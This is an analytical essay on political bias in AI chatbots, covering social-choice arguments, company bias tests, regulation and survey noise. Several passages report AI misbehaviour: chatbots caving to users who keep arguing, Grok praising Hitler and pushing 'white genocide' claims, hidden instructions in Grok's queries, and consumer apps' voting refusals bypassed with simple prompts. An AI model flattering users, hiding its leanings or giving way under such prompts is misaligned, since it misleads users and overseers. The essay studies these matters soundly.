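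When the task was to argue for a given side, all six models did so almost perfectly. The user's influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and the models' own choices had almost none. But when the task was to help a user think, the models' replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46 per cent of the time when that position conflicted with the model's choice, and only 16 per cent when it matched. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not state a view as its own.

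The effect varied greatly between models. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly went along with the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own choice. Since every model could argue either side when told to, Pradhan and colleagues attribute these differences to training, not to any limit of the technology. They measured how one-sided the answers were, not what users went on to believe. Neutrality of effect, in Rawls's sense, would be much harder to test.

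### One answer for two populations

If bias means distance from a surveyed population, simple arithmetic shows that one default answer cannot suit everybody. Suppose a share *p* of one population agrees with a statement and a share *q* of another does. Let *m* be the share of the time that a chatbot agrees when nobody has told it who is asking. Then, whatever *m* is,

|*m* − *p*| + |*m* − *q*| ≥ |*p* − *q*|.

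The left side is the sum of the chatbot's distances from the two populations, and the right side is the distance between the populations. Going from *p* to *q* through *m* cannot be shorter than going directly.

Suppose 70 per cent of people in one country agree that children should above all learn obedience, and 30 per cent in another. A chatbot that agrees half the time is 20 points from each country, or 40 in total. One that agrees 70 per cent of the time matches the first country exactly but is 40 points from the second. Any rate of agreement from 30 to 70 per cent gives the same total, and any rate outside that range gives a larger one. A chatbot that always agrees is 30 points from the first country and 70 from the second, a total of 100, and one that never agrees has the same total.

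By this standard, a chatbot can be neutral only if its answers depend on the user. If it agrees 70 per cent of the time with users from the first country and 30 per cent of the time with users from the second, both distances fall to zero. But the same inequality applies to any two groups that disagree within a country, such as old and young, so a chatbot that matches each national average is still at a distance from most such groups. A chatbot can also report that the two countries differ instead of agreeing or disagreeing. That may be the better answer, but surveys don't include it as an option.

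Researchers have proved similar results for other programs. Dai and Xiao describe one by Zhao and Gordon, an inequality that applies to programs that sort people into two classes. If 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would repay a loan, and a program approves the same share of each group, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Such limits may matter less in practice than they seem to. Bell and colleagues studied several definitions of fairness that no program can normally satisfy together, and on 18 real datasets they found many programs that came close to satisfying them all.

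The inequality sets only a minimum for the total distance. Chatbots at 30 per cent and 70 per cent are equally acceptable by this measure, although they suit different countries. A chatbot that always gives the same reply has a total distance of 100 points when 40 is possible, so more than half of that distance could be avoided without any information about the user.

### When the majority has no favourite

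Developers who ask many people and follow the majority may not find a fair default, because a majority can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This could happen if three equally large groups of raters compared three ways to answer "Help me talk to my mom".

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Defer to her | Share your feelings | Solve the problem |
| Second choice | Share your feelings | Solve the problem | Defer to her |
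| Third choice | Solve the problem | Defer to her | Share your feelings |

Two of the three groups prefer deferring over sharing feelings, two prefer sharing feelings over solving the problem, and two prefer solving the problem over deferring. Each group is consistent, yet for every answer there is another that two thirds of the raters prefer. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, any single fixed answer must go against one of the majority preferences in such a cycle.

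Preference training hides this problem because a reward model gives each answer a single score, and ranking answers by score cannot produce a cycle. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats fitting a reward model to raters who disagree as a way of combining their preferences, much like an election. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, have examined such methods since the 1950s.

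The most famous result in social choice theory is by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He considered voting rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without cycles. He added two conditions that sound harmless. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. And the collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on their opinion of C. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

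The usual solution is to drop the condition about C, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with 23 voters to show what happens then.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each option wins under one reasonable voting method. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant run-off voting removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, which makes B the winner.

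Halpern and colleagues explain that standard preference training for chatbots ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, at least with unlimited data and no constraints on the scores, so it would choose C. But the raters would have preferred B to C by 13 votes to 10 if the developer had never shown them A. Developers choose the candidate answers, so they can change which one wins by including an answer that comes last. The Borda count also tends to favor answers that nobody minds much over those that some people love and others hate, which may partly explain why chatbots can sound bland.

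Writers on AI draw different conclusions from Arrow's theorem. Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) infers that no unique voting rule can train AI systems while treating all raters equally. The Borda count and the other two methods all treat raters equally, but the theorem means that no rule is so clearly right that choosing it would involve no judgement. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should use social choice theory to choose a method deliberately, instead of defaulting to the one built into the training formula. They also suggest that a chatbot need not always give the same answer to a controversial question.

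Halpern and colleagues describe a precise way to do that, called the maximal lottery. It assigns probabilities to the answers so that no single answer or other mixture of answers would beat the lottery on average. In the example about mothers, each answer gets a probability of one third. For the 23 voters, the probabilities are 7/11 for B, 3/11 for A and 1/11 for C, the winner under the Borda count. The lottery is fairer to the population as a whole, but each user still receives one answer. Fisher and colleagues point out that this limits randomness in general, because a model that is neutral on average can be biased in any particular reply. A developer can instead have the model list several answers in one reply, or train different models for different groups.

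Cycles require at least three options, and they disappear if everyone ranks the options by how close they are to their own favourite point on a single line, such as left to right in politics. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but not how often real raters' rankings cause trouble.

### A different meaning of "bias"

Computer scientists also use "bias" in a technical sense, and bias of that kind is inevitable, as Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose a program learns to recognise spam from three yes-or-no facts about an email: whether the sender is known, whether it contains a link, and whether it has an attachment. That makes eight possible kinds of email. If the program has seen five of them, eight different rules fit everything it has seen, because each of the three remaining kinds could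 be spam or not. For any unseen kind, four of those rules classify it as spam and four do not. To make a prediction, the program needs some further basis for choosing among the rules, such as a preference for simple ones, and Mitchell called any such basis a bias.

Language models need biases of this kind to learn grammar, and a program that predicts tides needs them too. They are not political views. Two models of the same design would share them, but would probably disagree about obedience if one learned from Saudi newspapers and the other from Swedish ones. So the fact that every learner needs a bias doesn't show that every chatbot must have an ideology. The two may be connected in some cases. For instance, a learner that favours common patterns over rare ones might neglect minority opinions, but only experiments could establish that.

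### Eight ways to come closer

Fisher and colleagues think perfect neutrality is impossible, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to single answers, three to a whole chatbot and one to the whole market. They judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control of the information they get. The table shows their judgements, with a question about banning handguns as an example.

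| Technique | What happens when a user asks whether to ban handguns | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts, such as the number of gun owners | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
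| Output transparency | It takes a side and says that the answer is one-sided | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective neutrality | It takes the user's side | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the chatbot's general leanings | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots that lean different ways | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

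No technique has a "yes" in every column, and none is both safe and under the user's control. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and some are debatable. Uniform neutrality does best, with a "yes" in four of the five columns. But a chatbot that gave everyone the same socialist answer would satisfy uniform neutrality, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that uniform answers may still be biased.

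Refusal has drawbacks that the table does not show. It could keep members of a minority from learning their legal rights, and a chatbot that refuses questions from only one side is biased overall. Avoidance can mislead more subtly. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may take that figure as a recommendation.

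Reasonable pluralism is closest to what most people mean by a balanced answer. Fisher and colleagues take the term from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so the developer has to decide which views qualify. Including too many views makes answers long and can give weak claims the same standing as strong ones, but including too few is also a bias.

A uniformly neutral chatbot gives everyone the same answer, which cannot match two populations that disagree, as the inequality shows. A reflectively neutral chatbot adapts its answers to its users, so it can match both populations, but it may also confirm users' prejudices and keep other views from them. Users seem to approve of balanced answers almost as much as answers that argue their side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, people on the more conservative side of an issue rated answers that argued their case at 0.74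 and balanced answers at 0.68. On the more liberal side, the ratings were 0.75 and 0.69.

Transparency means telling people about a chatbot's bias without removing it. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a chatbot's economic and social leanings, with separate versions for different countries and languages. They warn that a ruling party could demand a label that encouraged support for its leader. They also cite evidence that a biased chatbot can influence people who know about its bias. Diversity depends on such labels, because users need to know chatbots' leanings to choose sensibly among them. It also requires chatbots with different leanings, and most leaned liberal at the time.

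### Testing the approximations

Fisher and colleagues then examined which techniques chatbots already used. Dai and Xiao report that the test covered nine models and 7,314 queries, but the published results cover ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. The queries included voting procedures, human rights, political opinions, conspiracy theories and plainly harmful requests. For each type, the researchers used a decision tree to choose the response they wanted. For example, a question about where to vote called for a direct answer, and a question about gun control called for reasonable pluralism.

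GPT-4o came closest to these targets among the four models that the researchers discuss in detail. It refused every harmful request and gave several views in 99.3 per cent of its answers to political questions. Llama took a side without saying so in 8.1 per cent of its answers to those questions, and R1 did in 20.8 per cent. But GPT-4o had an advantage because the researchers also used it to classify all the answers, including its own. Human checkers agreed with 75 per cent of its classifications in a sample of 15 answers for each set of questions.

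Setting the targets involved political judgement. For statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer that did not balance opposing views. Claude missed this target on 69 per cent of the statements because it gave several perspectives. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Declaration in 1948, partly because of the right to change one's religion. Researchers who treat the Declaration as common ground are deciding which disagreements are fair, and the paradox about tolerance implies that every test requires such a decision.

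Even so, the arguments against neutrality cannot explain the gap between R1 and GPT-4o on political questions. They apply equally to every chatbot, so they cannot explain why one model took sides in a fifth of its answers and the other in fewer than one in a hundred. They don't predict a Western or liberal skew either, since they would hold just as well for a chatbot whose answers matched Saudi opinion. Perfect neutrality is impossible in principle, but the direction and size of a chatbot's skew must have other causes.

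## The view that bias comes from choices developers can change

AI companies, conservative critics of chatbots and the US government treat political bias as a product fault that developers can measure and reduce. Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, their view holds as long as the size and direction of a chatbot's lean depend on decisions that developers could make differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins with the goal that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction."

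The critics usually complain that chatbots lean left. In April 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Donald Trump, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI tended to frame political and social topics from the centre-left. It called for more transparency, according to Political Bytes (2026).

Small changes can reduce the lean, which is one reason to think it is correctable. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw many of the models as more neutral, and trusted them more, after a slight change to the prompt. That would be surprising if centuries of unequal writing had permanently fixed the answers. But the associations behind the answers may remain, as with GPT-4o-mini's refusals.

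### How the companies measure bias

OpenAI considers a chatbot biased if it dismisses a user's viewpoint, amplifies a user's political language, presents a political opinion as its own, covers only one side where several are legitimate, or refuses to discuss politics without good reason. Its researchers wrote roughly 500 questions, asking about each of 100 topics from five political positions. On immigration, the angriest liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the angriest conservative one asks why the army isn't stopping an invasion.

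GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then scored every answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The models were close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on angry ones. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones.

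OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even these did not score zero, so the company is aiming for a low score rather than zero. A model's overall score also does not show which way it leans. A chatbot that inflamed liberals and conservatives equally could score as badly as one that inflamed only liberals.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. Most responses in the sample had nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be higher. If one response in a hundred was political, up to 1 per cent of those could be biased. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news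 to four chatbots. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time. That figure includes factual errors, so neither figure gives the share of political answers that are biased.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, aims for even-handedness, which it defines as giving opposing views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One request in a pair might ask for an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an argument for the Republicans'.

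Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic has found that these prompts can noticeably affect the result.

Because readers might distrust a company that uses its own model as the judge, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. The two models could still be making the same mistakes. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what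 the user had asked.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed by rewarding answers that fit written character traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. It also adds instructions on political topics to the system prompt of its own chatbot. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow these standards and can configure it to reflect their own views.

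When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and blamed "the types of training data available on the internet", 404 Media reported. Gizmodo noted that Meta had not disclosed what it trained Llama on, so outsiders could not check this explanation. Some experts told Axios that Meta seemed to be catering to the right more than pursuing neutrality (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025).

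Meta reported that Llama 4 declined fewer than 2 per cent of questions on debated topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3, and gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok. Meta did not publish the questions or explain the scoring. In Anthropic's test seven months later, Llama 4 refused more often than any other model, at 9 per cent, and scored 30 points below a newer version of Grok.

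### Whether good scores carry over

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six models more than two dozen political questions. Academic researchers had developed the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The table compares the results, reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, with Anthropic's and with those of a third test, by the company Vetto.

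| Company | Even-handedness score, Anthropic | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, *Washington Post* | Scenarios passed at first attempt, Vetto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 30% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 72% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 57% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 34% (GPT-5.5) |

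Anthropic and the *Post* rank the four companies in the same order, but the gap between Google and OpenAI is only 8 points in Anthropic's test and 73 in the *Post*'s. The tests used different model versions and different tasks. Many of Anthropic's requests name the side to argue for, and Pradhan and colleagues found that models can argue for a named side almost perfectly while still steering a user who wants help thinking toward their own choice. The *Post* asked about policy without naming a side and limited answers to 30 words. That limit leaves little room for a second argument and probably increased the share of one-sided answers.

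Vetto's test, which ranks Google last, uses simulated users with various political views who press the model throughout a conversation. It checks whether the model holds its position and declines to endorse theirs. The most common failure was giving in. A developer could therefore train a model to give a balanced first reply and still have one that agrees with users who keep arguing. Anthropic and OpenAI both score a model's response to a question, and Anthropic acknowledges that its test covers only one reply to one short prompt.

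An experiment at Anthropic shows how training for a test can mislead a developer, though it tested misbehaviour in ethical dilemmas, not political bias. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test. The models' scores on that test improved, but they did no better on separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas carried over much further, and the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and why, also helped. If politics works the same way, a developer who trains a model on pairs of opposing essays may learn little from a high score on a test of such pairs, but the effects of training that explains why balance matters might last.

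Developers concede part of this. Anthropic writes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and that other measures might give quite different results. It released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could run the test and improve it. OpenAI objects to multiple-choice political quizzes because they cover only a small part of what people do with a chatbot. These replies are fair, but they make it hard for a company to claim success based on one number.

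The political middle also differs between countries. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, such as whether to nationalise schools, and compared them with the parties' positions. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models favoured no single party and usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok the exception. Two of the five models near the middle, GPT and DeepSeek, came from the companies whose models gave the most one-sidedly left-leaning answers in the *Post*'s test. The studies' different tasks may explain the different results, but an answer in the Swedish middle may also be left of the American middle.

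### Google's images and xAI's Grok

Companies that try to correct a bias can create a new one. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew America's founders and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of various races. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. The company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

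The original problem was real, since earlier image generators tended to draw doctors as white men and cleaners as dark-skinned women. Variety is a sensible default for "a doctor", but it produces errors for "a pope" or "a Viking". The episode supports the view that developers' choices matter, because nothing in the historical record would lead a model to draw a black Founding Father. It also shows that a correction can do harm when it affects requests the developer had not considered.

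Grok is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a chatbot's politics. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has promoted it as a truth-seeking alternative to "woke" rivals, has repeatedly changed its instructions and has published many of them. The experiment is rough because xAI also changed the underlying model and its search tools during the same period.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In early July, xAI itself told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (*New York Times*, 2025) compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions under successive sets of instructions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government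 and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

That same week, Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, but later mostly blamed a separate update instructing Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. The requirement that claims be substantiated did not prevent the posts, whichever instruction was responsible.

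Later tests confirm that Grok has changed, but unevenly. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted. In the *Post*'s test a year after the Hitler episode, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. On trans rights it offered only right-leaning arguments, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone had intervened on certain topics, and suggests that Grok's lean on other topics came from training on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers.

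Gab, a right-wing social network, has had even less success. It says it built its chatbot, Arya, on "Christian values and conservative principles", but in the *Post*'s test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. That result is hard to explain if the left lean comes from the politics of Silicon Valley's staff. Gab had strong reasons to remove the lean but failed, though a small company may lack the money or skill to retrain a model thoroughly.

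An October 2026 study gave a very different picture of Grok. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. Local opinion made limited difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

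Much of Grok's preference seems to have come from its web searches. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and X in 41 per cent. Without access to the web, it refused to choose in 27 cases out of 30, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's queries. A developer could therefore change a chatbot's politics by changing only its search tool. OpenAI's evaluation would miss such a change because it excludes answers that depend on web search.

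OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the interface for programmers, with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. This is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT, but *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh later bypassed the consumer apps' restrictions with simple prompts. The apps then recommended largely the same candidates as before, so their refusals had hidden the preference without removing it.

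Two models built by similar methods gave nearly opposite answers, one 97 per cent Democratic and the other 92 per cent Republican, so the technology does not dictate which party a chatbot favours. A determined developer could probably reach an even split between the parties. But a model that is even on candidates could still favour one side on taxes or abortion, as Grok's uneven shifts suggest. None of these tests shows that anyone has eliminated a lean across all subjects and ways of asking.

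### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. When Trump signed the executive order setting this requirement in July 2025, he said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) directs agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it is a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order cites the Gemini images, without naming Google, as an example of sacrificing accuracy to DEI.

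The neutrality principle contains two demands. Models "shall be neutral" in their answers, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them. A model that picked up a left-wing lean from the web, against its developer's wishes, would fail the first demand but meet the second, which is close to Rawls's neutrality of aim. Under the order, officials must also allow for technical limitations, and companies can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

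All the order's examples of ideology come from one side, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. A company anxious to keep its contracts could well decide it is safer for its chatbot to say little about racial discrimination, even where there is good evidence of it.

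Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Companies must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was made and tested, help for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. They can also ask about any change a company made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office renews it.

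Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that companies will be assessing their own systems. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) regards bias as inherent in the data and design of every AI system, but still wants stricter rules, with independent testing and a review of existing contracts. Her organisation and others told the budget office that Grok breaks the order, citing its claims about white genocide and its doubts about the Holocaust's death toll. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. If officials enforce neutrality against only some companies, developers have a reason to please the administration, but not necessarily to be neutral.

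Companies that sell to the government have questioned whether they can meet the order's requirements. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, complained that draft contract terms were vague and that models that produce probable answers cannot be perfectly accurate, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The alliance proposed a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts".

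The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, largely gave way. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models factual. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend them at any time. The Pentagon's guidance, issued three weeks later, describes compliance with the original principles as mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A company could therefore face different neutrality standards in different contracts.

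### Socialist values by law

China requires chatbots offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values" rather than to be neutral. The official list of these values includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The requirement is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, which also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity.

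A 2024 Chinese technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets tests for chatbots. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another list, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by having the chatbot avoid politics altogether.

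Chinese regulators thus assume that developers can steer a model towards chosen values, though they allow for some failures. Their target is easier to check than America's, because an examiner can compare an answer with an official position, whereas American officials have to decide what a neutral answer would be. Chinese regulators intend a chatbot that passes to favour official positions, so it would be heavily biased if judged by how evenly it treats different views.

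Even this control seems to cover only the subjects that regulators care about. China still executes people, yet DeepSeek's V4 Pro produced an argument against the death penalty in the *Post*'s test, and 70 per cent of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The questions were American and in English, so its developers probably didn't have to test the model on anything like them. Like xAI with trans rights, DeepSeek may have changed its model's answers on selected topics and left the rest mostly as they were after training.

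## The view that part of the measured bias is noise or accuracy

Critics, companies and governments all rely on tests of what chatbots say, but some researchers doubt that these tests measure bias. One concern is that a chatbot's answers to questionnaires designed for people reflect incidental details of wording. Another is that part of the measured lean comes from correct answers, which no developer should want to change.

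### A place on the map near Finland

The best-known evidence of a Western skew comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), the ten questions behind the cultural map. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the answers over ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen". They then plotted the models on the map alongside 107 countries and territories.

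GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland, the nearest country, and 4.10 from Jordan, the most distant. GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearest to Sweden and GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands. All five models gave answers well towards the self-expression end of the horizontal axis. They differed more on the vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, and showed no trend over time.

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes: the English prompts, the mixture of training text and the values of OpenAI's American staff. They also warned that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation.

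### Measuring the noise

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test in 2026 with twelve models and the 88 countries that had complete data, to find out how much a model's position depended on phrasing and chance. To test phrasing, they wrote 30 versions of the opening instruction, combining ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones. The neutral tone copied that of Tao and colleagues, the friendly one used phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one demanded a direct and decisive answer. To test chance, they gave each model one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance element in a reply.

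For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models.

Each variation is a standard deviation, the typical distance of answers from their average. On the question about which goals a country should put first, GPT-4o's answers varied by 0.42 when the question was repeated and by 1.14 when it was reworded, while the average answer varied by 0.67 from model to model. The ratio is therefore (0.42 + 1.14) / 0.67, or about 2.3. Because GPT-4o's own answers varied more than the models' averages did, a single reply reveals little about how it differs from the other models. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time, so its ratio was 0.

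The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs for which the researchers could calculate it, and exceeded 2 for 14. More capable models were not always steadier. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer to the question about homosexuality differed from its first reply for 25 of the 29 other wordings.

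A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B, a small French model, by 2.41 units on the map, more than the distance of about 1.6 between GPT-4o and Uruguay in Tao and colleagues' study. At the other extreme, tone moved the Chinese model Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

Researchers could not place some models on the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about homosexuality or abortion in all 30 versions, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to say how proud it was of its nationality. AceGPT has no nationality, so refusing was arguably the best answer. But questions like these separate countries most clearly, so researchers learn less from this survey when a model is better trained to stay out of moral disputes.

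### What survives the noise

These results make it hard to defend any claim about a model's exact position. A researcher who reports that a chatbot is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands may be reporting the effect of one phrase. If wording effects were independent, averaging ten versions of the wording would cut the typical error to about a third, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of versions. But Tao and colleagues' ten versions all had the same neutral tone, so averaging them could not remove the effect of tone.

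The noise does less to undermine the claim that models share a lean, because Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio compares the noise with differences between models, not between countries. If all twelve models gave nearly the same Swedish answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio could be huge despite the obvious skew. A ratio above 1 is therefore a good reason not to rank models against each other, but it is weak evidence against a shared lean.

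When the tone was neutral, all ten models that could be placed fell in the self-expression half of the map, with horizontal positions from 0.88 for Google's Gemma 2 2B to 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values, so the neutral wording had not created the lean.

The models split on the vertical axis, with six in the secular half and four in the traditional half. Their shared lean towards self-expression has held up, but that is a less specific finding than a resemblance to Protestant Europe, since Uruguay is also in the self-expression half of the map.

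Neither study can establish why the models lean this way, because both used only English questions and neither varied the training text or the developers. Nguyen and Ahmad add that training text alone does not explain the results well for the Chinese and Arabic-oriented models they tested.

### Quizzes that force an answer

Researchers had already found similar problems with political tests. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The quiz offers four levels of agreement or disagreement but no neutral option. Ten of twelve earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models had pressed the models to choose an option.

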